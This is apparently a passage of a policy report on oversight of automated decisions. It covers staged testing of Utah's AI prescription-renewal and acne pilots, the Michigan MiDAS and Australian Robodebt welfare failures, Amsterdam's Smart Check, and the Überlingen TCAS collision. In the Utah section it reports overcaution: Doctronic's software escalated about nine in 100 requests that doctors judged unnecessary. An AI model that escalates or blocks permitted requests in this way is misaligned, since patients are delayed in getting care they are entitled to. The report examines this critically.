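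Later agreements are more specific. Legion Health's software renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to a comparison of the two pilots by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Nolla Health's software diagnoses mild to moderate acne and chooses the first treatment. Two doctors must approve each prescription at first, and Nolla can apply to move to the next stage only if agreement is at least 95% over hundreds of cases. The software must also never have missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment by the AI.

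The lower pass mark for the software that makes diagnoses makes some sense. Doctors probably differ more over how to treat a new patient's acne than over whether to continue an antidepressant that is working. Nolla can also prescribe only creams and similar treatments for the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake. The separate rule about hard stops is a good idea, because a missed pregnancy and a minor difference of opinion count equally towards a percentage.

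### What 250 cases can prove

If the software makes no errors in a random sample of 250 cases, the usual 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 1.2%. When the software errs on a share *e* of all cases, the probability that a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *e* that makes this probability 5%, which is approximately 3 divided by *n*.

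The same method works when the sample contains some errors or disagreements, although the formula is longer:

| Result of the test | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None in 250 | 0% | 1.2% |
| None in 1,000 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 4 in 250, the most Legion's first test allows | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| 9 in 1,000, the most Legion's second test allows | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 in 100, a 95% pass mark on a small sample | 5% | 10.2% |

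Nolla's test covers hundreds of cases. With 15 disagreements in 300 cases, also a 95% agreement rate, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate falls to about 7.6%. The sample size matters as much as the pass mark, so an agreement should state both. If Doctronic checked only 10% of the 1,000 cases in its second stage and found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%, ten times as high as if doctors had checked them all and found none.

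A pass mark can also let through software that is not good enough, or hold back software that is. If doctors would disagree with a system on 3% of requests in the long run, it would still have about a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test, by getting an easy run of cases. A system with a long-run rate of 1%, well within the standard, would have about an 11% chance of failing. Legion's second test could catch a system that passed the first by luck, but by then patients are receiving medicines before a doctor has looked at the request.

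These calculations treat all requests as alike, but they differ because they can be for any of 192 drugs. If requests were spread evenly across the drugs, 250 patients would provide 1.3 cases per drug. In practice, common blood pressure tablets would probably make up a large share, and many drugs would not appear at all. A drug that accounts for one request in 500 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 250. The software could therefore complete the first stage without being tested on some of the drugs it would later renew on its own.

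The monthly checks in the third stage have a similar weakness. Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake with one of them. Doctors who review a random 5% have a 5% chance of seeing that mistake, so they would take 20 months on average to find the first one. If ten renewals a month were wrong, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one each month. Doctors would learn more from the same number of reviews if they checked a larger share of the riskier drugs and a smaller share of the vitamins.

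### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations. For every 100 requests, this gives approximately:

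| The software's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 recommended for renewal | 65 | 7 |
| 28 escalated to a doctor | 19 | 9 |

In the seven disputed cases, the doctor wanted more information before renewing. This did not mean that the patient should have stopped the medicine, so the renewals were not necessarily mistakes. A second doctor reviewed these cases and sided with the software in about two-thirds of them. In the rest, roughly two of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed the prescription but both doctors wanted more information first.

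Counting a renewal as correct if either doctor accepted it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. The 97% figure is too generous to serve as a test, because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned and so could only raise the rate. Some second doctors would probably have questioned renewals that the first had accepted.

The state attributes much of the disagreement to ordinary differences between doctors, which are common. But second doctors questioned about a third of the disputed renewals. If the objections had been pure chance, they would have questioned only about 9%, the share that first doctors questioned overall. Unless the second doctors were influenced by the first doctor's opinion, many of these cases lacked something a careful doctor would want to know.

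Doctronic would have failed by Legion's standard, which allows four disagreements in 250 recommendations. Agreement of 91% means about 22 disagreements in 250, and even the generous figure of 97% means seven or eight. The comparison isn't quite fair because Legion's list of medicines is narrower, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of standard.

The results also omit the number of requests they are based on, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommendations, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000, the range would be about 89% to 93%. A state that publishes percentages should also publish the counts.

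The other nine disagreements were escalations that the doctor considered unnecessary. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), patients whose requests the software escalated got a telehealth appointment. The state writes there that it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no rush to reduce it. For most patients, an unnecessary escalation presumably meant some delay and an appointment they didn't need.

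Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This change might spare some of the nine patients an appointment, but the software would probably also approve some of the 19 requests it was right to escalate. The results so far would also become weaker evidence, because they come from the more cautious version. Under the agreement, patients count towards each stage, and the count does not have to restart when the software changes. In breast screening, a shift in scores was enough to make an old threshold unusable, so after a substantial change to Doctronic's threshold, doctors should at least review every case in a fresh sample.

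### Is agreement with doctors the right test?

Agreement is quick and inexpensive to measure, and a low rate is a useful warning, but a high rate is harder to interpret. The doctors in the published results work for Doctronic, which benefits if they agree with its software. They also see the software's recommendation before making their own judgement, which makes automation bias more likely. They questioned 9% of the renewals, so they were not simply approving everything. But they disagreed much more often when the software was cautious, and the company wants more approvals. This pattern could reflect the company's interests or a system that is truly overcautious, and only reviewers from outside the company can settle which.

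Two outside doctors could independently judge each request without seeing the software's answer. The state could then compare how often the software agrees with a doctor to how often the doctors agree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, but the five-month results can't confirm the slides' claim if second doctors saw only disputed renewals. The slides also state that Utah has arranged an independent evaluation.

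Independent reviewers would still miss an error if the file left out the decisive fact. The 97% figure refers to renewals that a doctor found appropriate based on the information the software had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what this information may lack. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient received but doesn't reliably show broken-leg cases, such as blood test results, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. If a patient doesn't mention a new diagnosis, the software and the doctor will both approve the renewal, and the state will count it as a success.

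The memorandum considered requiring patients either to give access to their full medical record or to have a free telehealth appointment. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and record the reason when they decline. A strict rule might exclude the people who most need another way to get medicine, and the memorandum cites an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also points out that doctors' offices often process renewals in batches with little individual checking, and that a Utah pharmacist can already supply up to 30 days of many medicines in an emergency without a doctor's approval.

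These are good reasons not to compare the software with an ideal doctor who has read every record. The memorandum is less convincing when it argues that full records would add little because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum names among the drugs for which blood tests can matter. The memorandum also proposes compulsory blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, and on several blood thinners. It acknowledges that missing records matter most in treating long-term conditions, which is what Doctronic does.

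Patient outcomes would reveal mistakes that the software and the doctor share, just as interval cancers reveal what both missed on a mammogram. The state could randomly assign willing patients to the software or to ordinary renewals, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. This would need far more patients than the 1,250 that the first two stages together cover. If 1% of patients normally go to hospital because of a medicine within a few months, researchers would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%.

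The state therefore couldn't reasonably demand proof about hospital visits before the second stage, but it could base the early steps on how often doctors agree with the system. It could then require evidence about outcomes before it lets doctors stop reviewing most renewals. Its current agreement with Doctronic does little to ensure this. The agreement provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes and requires the company to report any harm it learns about, but the measures for moving between stages don't include patients' health.

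About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between its software and the doctors on a published scale, and put none of those it reported above a minor-to-moderate risk. These results are only slightly reassuring, because even if one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 renewals. Doctors were also approving every request, so the absence of harm is better evidence about the combined arrangement than about the software alone. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the state considers harm to typical users unlikely.

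The same report says there is no robust evidence of benefits yet, though some users like being able to make requests at any hour and in several languages. The potential gain is large. The memorandum cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year after failing to take their medicines as prescribed. But people also skip medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would do little about these. As long as doctors still check every case, the pilot can't save them much time.

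### The medical board asks the state to stop

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects and new interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may spend months or years on an unsuitable treatment. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

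The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The board has only an advisory role. The state invited it to examine the pilot's data and future proposals, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

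The reply is a good argument against suspension during the first stage, when a doctor could still catch the software's mistakes. It is much less convincing on the board's wider concern about renewals that no doctor has assessed, which the later stages are meant to allow. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become occasional instead of continuous, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for continued oversight by doctors. The state could have met part of this concern without a suspension by publishing the results Doctronic would need before moving to the next stage.

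### Liability and the spread to new tasks

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor and member of Utah's advisory group on healthcare AI, has raised concerns about who is accountable for mistakes and about the system's scope gradually widening. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that it was unclear whether the company behind the AI would have the same responsibility, because courts had not yet had to decide. Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers its AI.

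The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May 2026 memorandum, the state called for Doctronic to remove the malpractice disclaimer and exempt renewals from the damages limit. Utah now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry insurance or cover the risk themselves.

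*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract. The agreement also protects the doctor whose name appears on a renewal, provided the doctor relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. In its published answers, the state nevertheless describes this doctor as an accountable practitioner and says that licensing standards are untouched. A patient may still be able to sue, but the agreement removes one of the doctor's main reasons to check the software's decision, which is the risk of professional discipline for relying on it.

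Utah has already widened the scope through new agreements with other companies. On 5 October 2026, less than a year after signing with Doctronic, the state announced three more pilots. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI will renew prescriptions, Nolla will treat acne, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. The last two go beyond continuing a treatment that a doctor chose. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable medicines, which it left off its original list for safety, once it has shown that its system works.

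Each extension needs its own evidence. Results for renewals don't show whether software can diagnose a skin condition, and results for tablets that patients have taken for years may not apply to injections. Utah seems to accept this, at least for Nolla. Nolla's agreement has its own pass mark, a short list of treatments and a rule that any severe incident returns every case to a doctor's review. That fallback would be useful in the renewal pilots too.

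### The amended contract

By October 2026, the state's published answers also described changes to Doctronic's contract. The state removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The May memorandum had proposed extra checks for certain drugs. For example, before renewing any of three blood thinners, the software would ask about bleeding, planned surgery and newly started painkillers, and would send the request to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The patient would also need up-to-date blood tests and regular visits.

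The most important change is that each medication group now leaves the first stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, though the state still has to approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the original drug list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second stage. This solves much of the problem of testing 192 drugs on 250 patients. For instance, the class of blood thinners, which has only five drugs, can no longer advance because of good results for antacids.

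The new rule counts prescriptions, however, while the old agreement counted patients. Doctronic says many users come back almost immediately for a second or third medicine. Renewals for the same person share a medical history and gaps in the records, so 250 prescriptions may provide less evidence than 250 patients would. The published change also doesn't include a pass mark.

After seven months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage, in which doctors review every request. Its original term ended in October 2026, and the state must decide whether to extend it. Under the new rule, the groups with the fewest requests will stay under full review the longest. This is inconvenient for the company but sensible for drugs on which the software has had little testing.

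## Welfare debts and fraud findings in Michigan and Australia: what happened when human checks were removed

Michigan and Australia automated welfare decisions in the 2010s and removed most of the human checks at once, whereas Utah is reducing doctors' review of prescription renewals in stages. Michigan used software to decide whether people had committed unemployment fraud, and Australia used it to calculate debts that welfare recipients supposedly owed. Unlike systems with approve-only authority, both could act against people without anyone's approval. Both also used a faulty method of working out when people had earned their money.

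### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state was short of money after the 2008 recession, and its Unemployment Insurance Agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state auditor also thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency wanted software to check eligibility and detect fraud, and it laid off many of its staff.

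The software compared claims with other records, including the wages that employers reported each quarter, and spread those wages evenly across the quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. The average is about $460 a week, so this person appears to have worked throughout and hidden the wages.

Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* summarises a lawsuit that a federal appeals court allowed to continue in 2019. According to the claimants, people under suspicion received an online multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't explain what they had supposedly done. The claimants said that if people failed to reply, or ticked any answer that counted as a "yes", the system issued a finding of fraud with no human review. The state auditor also described fraud findings that rested on innocuous questions,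 such as whether someone had applied for benefits because they needed the money, according to a claimants' lawyer in InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*.

A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, with interest, so $10,000 in benefits became a bill for more than $50,000. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency treated the finding as final, even if they had never received it. *Automated Stategraft*, by Kohl, who represented some of them, describes how the agency sent findings about claims from as far back as 2007 to addresses where the claimants no longer lived.

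Appealing in time did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman received benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that he protested promptly, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it reviewed the information he had sent, accepted that he had been entitled to every payment, and returned the money.

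### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings and decided that 20,965 were not fraud. Kohl applies the 93% rate to all of the system's findings, but it comes only from this first batch of reviews.

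The agency's final review, finished in August 2017, produced a lower rate. It covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty between October 2013 and August 2015 and had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the cases the computer decided alone from those it referred to an investigator.

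| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so human involvement may not explain why the error rate was half as high in the cases they handled. The cases it referred may have had stronger evidence from the start, in which case the investigators could have contributed very little.

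The investigators could also have contributed far more than the table suggests. The review covers only people who received a penalty, so it leaves out every accusation that an investigator dismissed. Suppose 85 of every 100 referred accusations were wrong, the same rate as for the computer alone, and investigators kept all 15 sound ones. If 44% of the surviving findings were wrong, about 12 of the 85 errors would have survived and the investigators would have dismissed the other 73. Without the number of dismissals, we can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

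In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. They still had to repay the excess, but without the fourfold penalty, so someone who had been overpaid $1,000 owed $1,000 instead of $5,000.

Figures from appeals are even harder to interpret. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. As with challenged calls in baseball, this figure is weak evidence about the findings that nobody contested. The final review avoids that problem because it covers the people who didn't appeal.

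The comparison does show that involving staff was not enough to make the findings reliable, since 44% is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with some staff involvement, explains much of this error rate. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

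About 34% of all the cases reviewed were reversed because of averaging, and about 13% for all other reasons combined. The staff involved had usually repeated the software's mistake instead of catching it. The agency now reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied week-by-week figures, which many employers would not do. Some of the claimants whose findings were reversed may therefore have concealed some income, but the agency had never had the evidence to prove it.

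Poor data added to the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into the system. As a result, the system often issued accusations without all the information it needed.

### Robodebt's income averaging

Australia made the same averaging error on a larger scale, and over whole years instead of quarters. Its scheme, popularly called Robodebt, compared the income welfare recipients had reported to the government with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from that report.

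Australian law based each benefit payment on a person's actual income in that fortnight. Employers usually reported a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. If the recipient did not explain a difference between that total and the income they had reported, the system divided the employer's total equally across the fortnights in the period.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half with no income. The employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Averaging this over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

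Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. The person correctly received A$500 a fortnight. With an income of A$500 they would have been entitled to only A$300, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights. The calculated debt is A$2,600, to which Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, even though the person owes nothing.

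A second person might earn A$500 every fortnight of the year, claim benefit for the same six months and declare no income. This person would have been overpaid by A$2,600. The two people have identical tax totals and benefit files, so no software could use those records to tell them apart, but their payslips would show the difference.

Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings are not steady. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had received debts based on averaging by late January 2017. They made up 76% of those who had gone through the first online version of the scheme.

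### Who had to prove what

The Australian government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed only the 20,000 or so cases a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required employers to provide more exact payment records. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate.

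Robodebt removed nearly all of these steps. The department treated the employer's total as sufficient evidence for a debt, and the recipient had to disprove the debt online. A witness at the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* inquiry said this made clients prove their innocence.

Many recipients could not do so. The department asked about income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website, and it had not tested the response screens with users.

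Some people made their own situation worse by cooperating. The letter asked recipients to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and many did because the annual total was correct. Nobody warned them that the system would then calculate a debt by spreading this amount over the year.

A larger group never replied. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department, partly because it wrote to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. The department could have referred the other 60% to a compliance officer, as it would have done before. Instead, it automatically raised debts against people who didn't reply, just as Michigan's system automatically made fraud findings against them. A person who had moved house was therefore worse off than one who could produce old payslips, although this had nothing to do with whether either of them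 owed money.

In September 2016, after a trial involving about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. That was about as many people as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Within months the press was reporting many demonstrably false debts, and some people had first heard about theirs from debt collectors. Newspapers also reported the suicide of a young man who had received a debt notice.

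### Why the warnings failed

Government lawyers identified the central problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, proposed the scheme in late 2014. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, consulted its own lawyers, who warned that averaging might be inconsistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. Separate policy advice warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.

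Part of this warning reached ministers. A document that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed on 20 February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for the Cabinet stated that no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. The commission did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had changed so fundamentally. New legislation would have retrospectively changed what people had been entitled to, which Parliament and the public would have resisted. It would also have put at risk a measure meant to provide most of A$1.7 billion in savings over five years.

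Some staff objected once the scheme was running. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, was getting misleading information. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her email to Campbell describing "a very dramatic change" in how compliance assessed income and recovered debts. At the time, ministers were publicly insisting that nothing had changed.

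The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have stopped the scheme that year. Social Services gave the Ombudsman new internal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but the advice cited no law. The department handed over the 2014 advice only when the Ombudsman asked for more, and with it gave an explanation that the commission later found to be untrue. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 did not address whether the scheme was legal. It concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information, which was correct only in the narrow sense that the software followed its rules. Ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

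Recipients could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services should have appealed against these rulings or stopped averaging. Instead, it corrected each case as the tribunal directed and kept using the same method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers had little chance of learning about them.

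In August 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it. When a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled a second case, Amato, with a court declaration to that effect, and in November it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

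The people who gave these warnings could object or correct a single debt, but the only people who could stop the scheme had promised savings that depended on averaging.

### How false debts looked like savings

Both systems repeated one mistake in every similar case, which tended to create debts for people who had worked for part of a period and claimed benefits for the rest. These debts added up to a large, steadily growing total that looked like success.

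Both people in the example above would have added A$2,600 to the debts that Human Services had raised. An agency that counts such debts as savings records a false debt as a gain until somebody disproves it. Recipients bore most of the loss from an error, while the department paid for reviews, so it had no financial reason to send any case for review, however likely an error was.

Michigan had a similar incentive. Kohl reports that the state's fund for penalties and interest rose from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS began. But much of what the agency demanded never became revenue. The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the staff-reviewed cases that it reversed in early 2017, and in many cases it had not collected any of the penalty.

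The Australian forecast was unrealistic even apart from averaging. Officials had counted 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years and expected about A$1.1 billion from reviewing them, or roughly A$1,270 each. But a discrepancy isn't necessarily a debt, and compliance officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most promising cases for each year, so the remaining cases were bound to yield less. The online system also confused so many people that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

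In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action that November. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The commission had put recommendations for civil and criminal investigations in a sealed chapter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the chapter is now public and that all the investigations it recommended are complete.

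Michigan refunded $20.8 million after its 2017 review. Claimants who wanted compensation for evictions, bankruptcies and ruined credit had to wait much longer, nearly nine years according to Carr. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages, and in January 2024 another court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

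### Would human review have been enough?

Both governments responded partly by restoring human checks. Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and now requires trained staff to make them. US federal guidance from 2023 also prevents other states from issuing fraud findings without human review. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

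The evidence supports human review only if the reviewers can look beyond the system's output. Michigan's staff confirmed thousands of findings based on averaged wages. Caseworkers who must follow an unlawful rule will also still make unlawful decisions. In 2015, Australia ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff handled the cases but still used the employer's total to raise a debt when the recipient did not respond.

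The older Australian process was safer because officers had to find evidence that the computer lacked. It was also slow, which limited the damage any mistake could do. At 20,000 cases a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review the 866,857 discrepancies, so the government could not have kept the same checks and achieved the savings it had promised. It could have reviewed the strongest cases properly and left the rest, many of which would not have been worth pursuing. The commission questioned how many of the debts were large enough to cover the cost of recovering them.

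Better software would not have solved the problem either. The commission described Robodebt as a set of rigid business rules that stayed in place until someone changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A modern AI model given the same annual totals still could not have distinguished between the two people in the example. It might have estimated which of them was more likely to owe money, but the law required evidence of what each person had earned.

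Someone therefore needs the authority to examine the rule itself. A lawyer could have done this with a single worked example before Robodebt began, and the lawyers at Social Services essentially did. An agency can also check a rule by investigating a small random sample of decisions. Utah needs hundreds of cases to detect a rare error, but a handful is enough to reveal an error rate of 85%. If Michigan had properly investigated ten automatic findings in the first month, it would probably have found eight or nine that it could not support. The investigators would have needed weekly wages from employers, because checking the findings against the same quarterly totals would have confirmed them.

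Several reforms address the rule as well as the individual case. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes the settlement of a federal lawsuit, which committed the agency to obtaining wage records it could match to particular weeks, sending fraud findings by post as well as email, and delaying collection while an appeal was pending. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the benefits to 100%. These changes would have helped Bauserman more than having an official simply approve the system's finding.

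In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and proposed a body to audit such systems. Other recommendations addressed how officials had contained earlier warnings. The Commission said that proposals to the Cabinet should include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that departments should record why they leave advice in draft, and that tribunals should publish important rulings on social security. If the tribunal's early rulings on averaging had been public, lawyers could have used them in other cases years before the scheme ended.

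### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave its software a much smaller role and tested it before relying on it. Smart Check, a machine-learning model, scored welfare applications for signs of fraud or error. A high score could send an application to an investigator, but the model could not refuse a benefit or create a debt. The most direct harm from a false alarm was an unnecessary investigation, which can be intrusive and delay urgently needed money.

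The city checked the model for discrimination before using it on new applications. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers reweighted the training data. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on real applications alongside its caseworkers. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate, and the city dropped it.

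The bias had seemed fixed in tests on old data, and only the pilot showed that it had returned in another form. The comparison with caseworkers was just as important, because even a model that treated every group equally would have been pointless if it chose cases no better than they did. Australia's 2015 pilots had also given clear warning that most people would not respond, but the government expanded Robodebt nationwide without properly evaluating the pilots.

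## Aircraft collision warnings: when the machine's instruction outranks the controller's

If an airliner's collision avoidance system issues an instruction to climb while an air traffic controller is telling the pilots to descend, the pilots must climb. It makes sense to give the machine priority here, although Michigan and Australia were wrong to let their software make the final decisions about welfare claimants.

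Controllers normally keep aircraft apart by watching them on radar and assigning them heights and routes. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort if this fails. It only gives instructions, and the pilots switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that automatically answers signals from other aircraft and from the ground, and reports the aircraft's height. TCAS sends out signals and measures how long each reply takes, which gives the distance to the other aircraft. Repeated measurements show how quickly that distance is shrinking. Every second, the system recalculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest, which is roughly:

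time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft that are 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots (nautical miles an hour) would meet in 36 seconds.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the TCAS warning thresholds above 20,000 feet. If two aircraft are due to pass too close in height, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds beforehand. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction despite its name, such as "climb, climb". The pilots should respond within five seconds and climb at 1,500 feet a minute.

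If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange signals so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Two aircraft that started at the same height would be about 1,500 feet apart vertically after half a minute at the required rates. If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, only one crew gets an instruction. If it has no working transponder, TCAS cannot detect it.

### The Überlingen collision

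On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller responsible for both, in Zurich, was working alone at two desks because his colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was concentrating on a third aircraft. Maintenance work had disabled his on-screen collision warning and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to phone him.

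BFU reconstructed the final minute from the flight recorders and TCAS data:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | – |
| 36 | TCAS says "climb" as the crew begins to descend | TCAS says "descend" and the crew obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew confirms it | – |
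| 22 | – | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 13 | – | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb", but the crew keeps descending | – |

The Tupolev's co-pilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot raised it again eight seconds before the collision, without success. By then the controller had turned back to the third aircraft, thinking he had solved the problem. The planes collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

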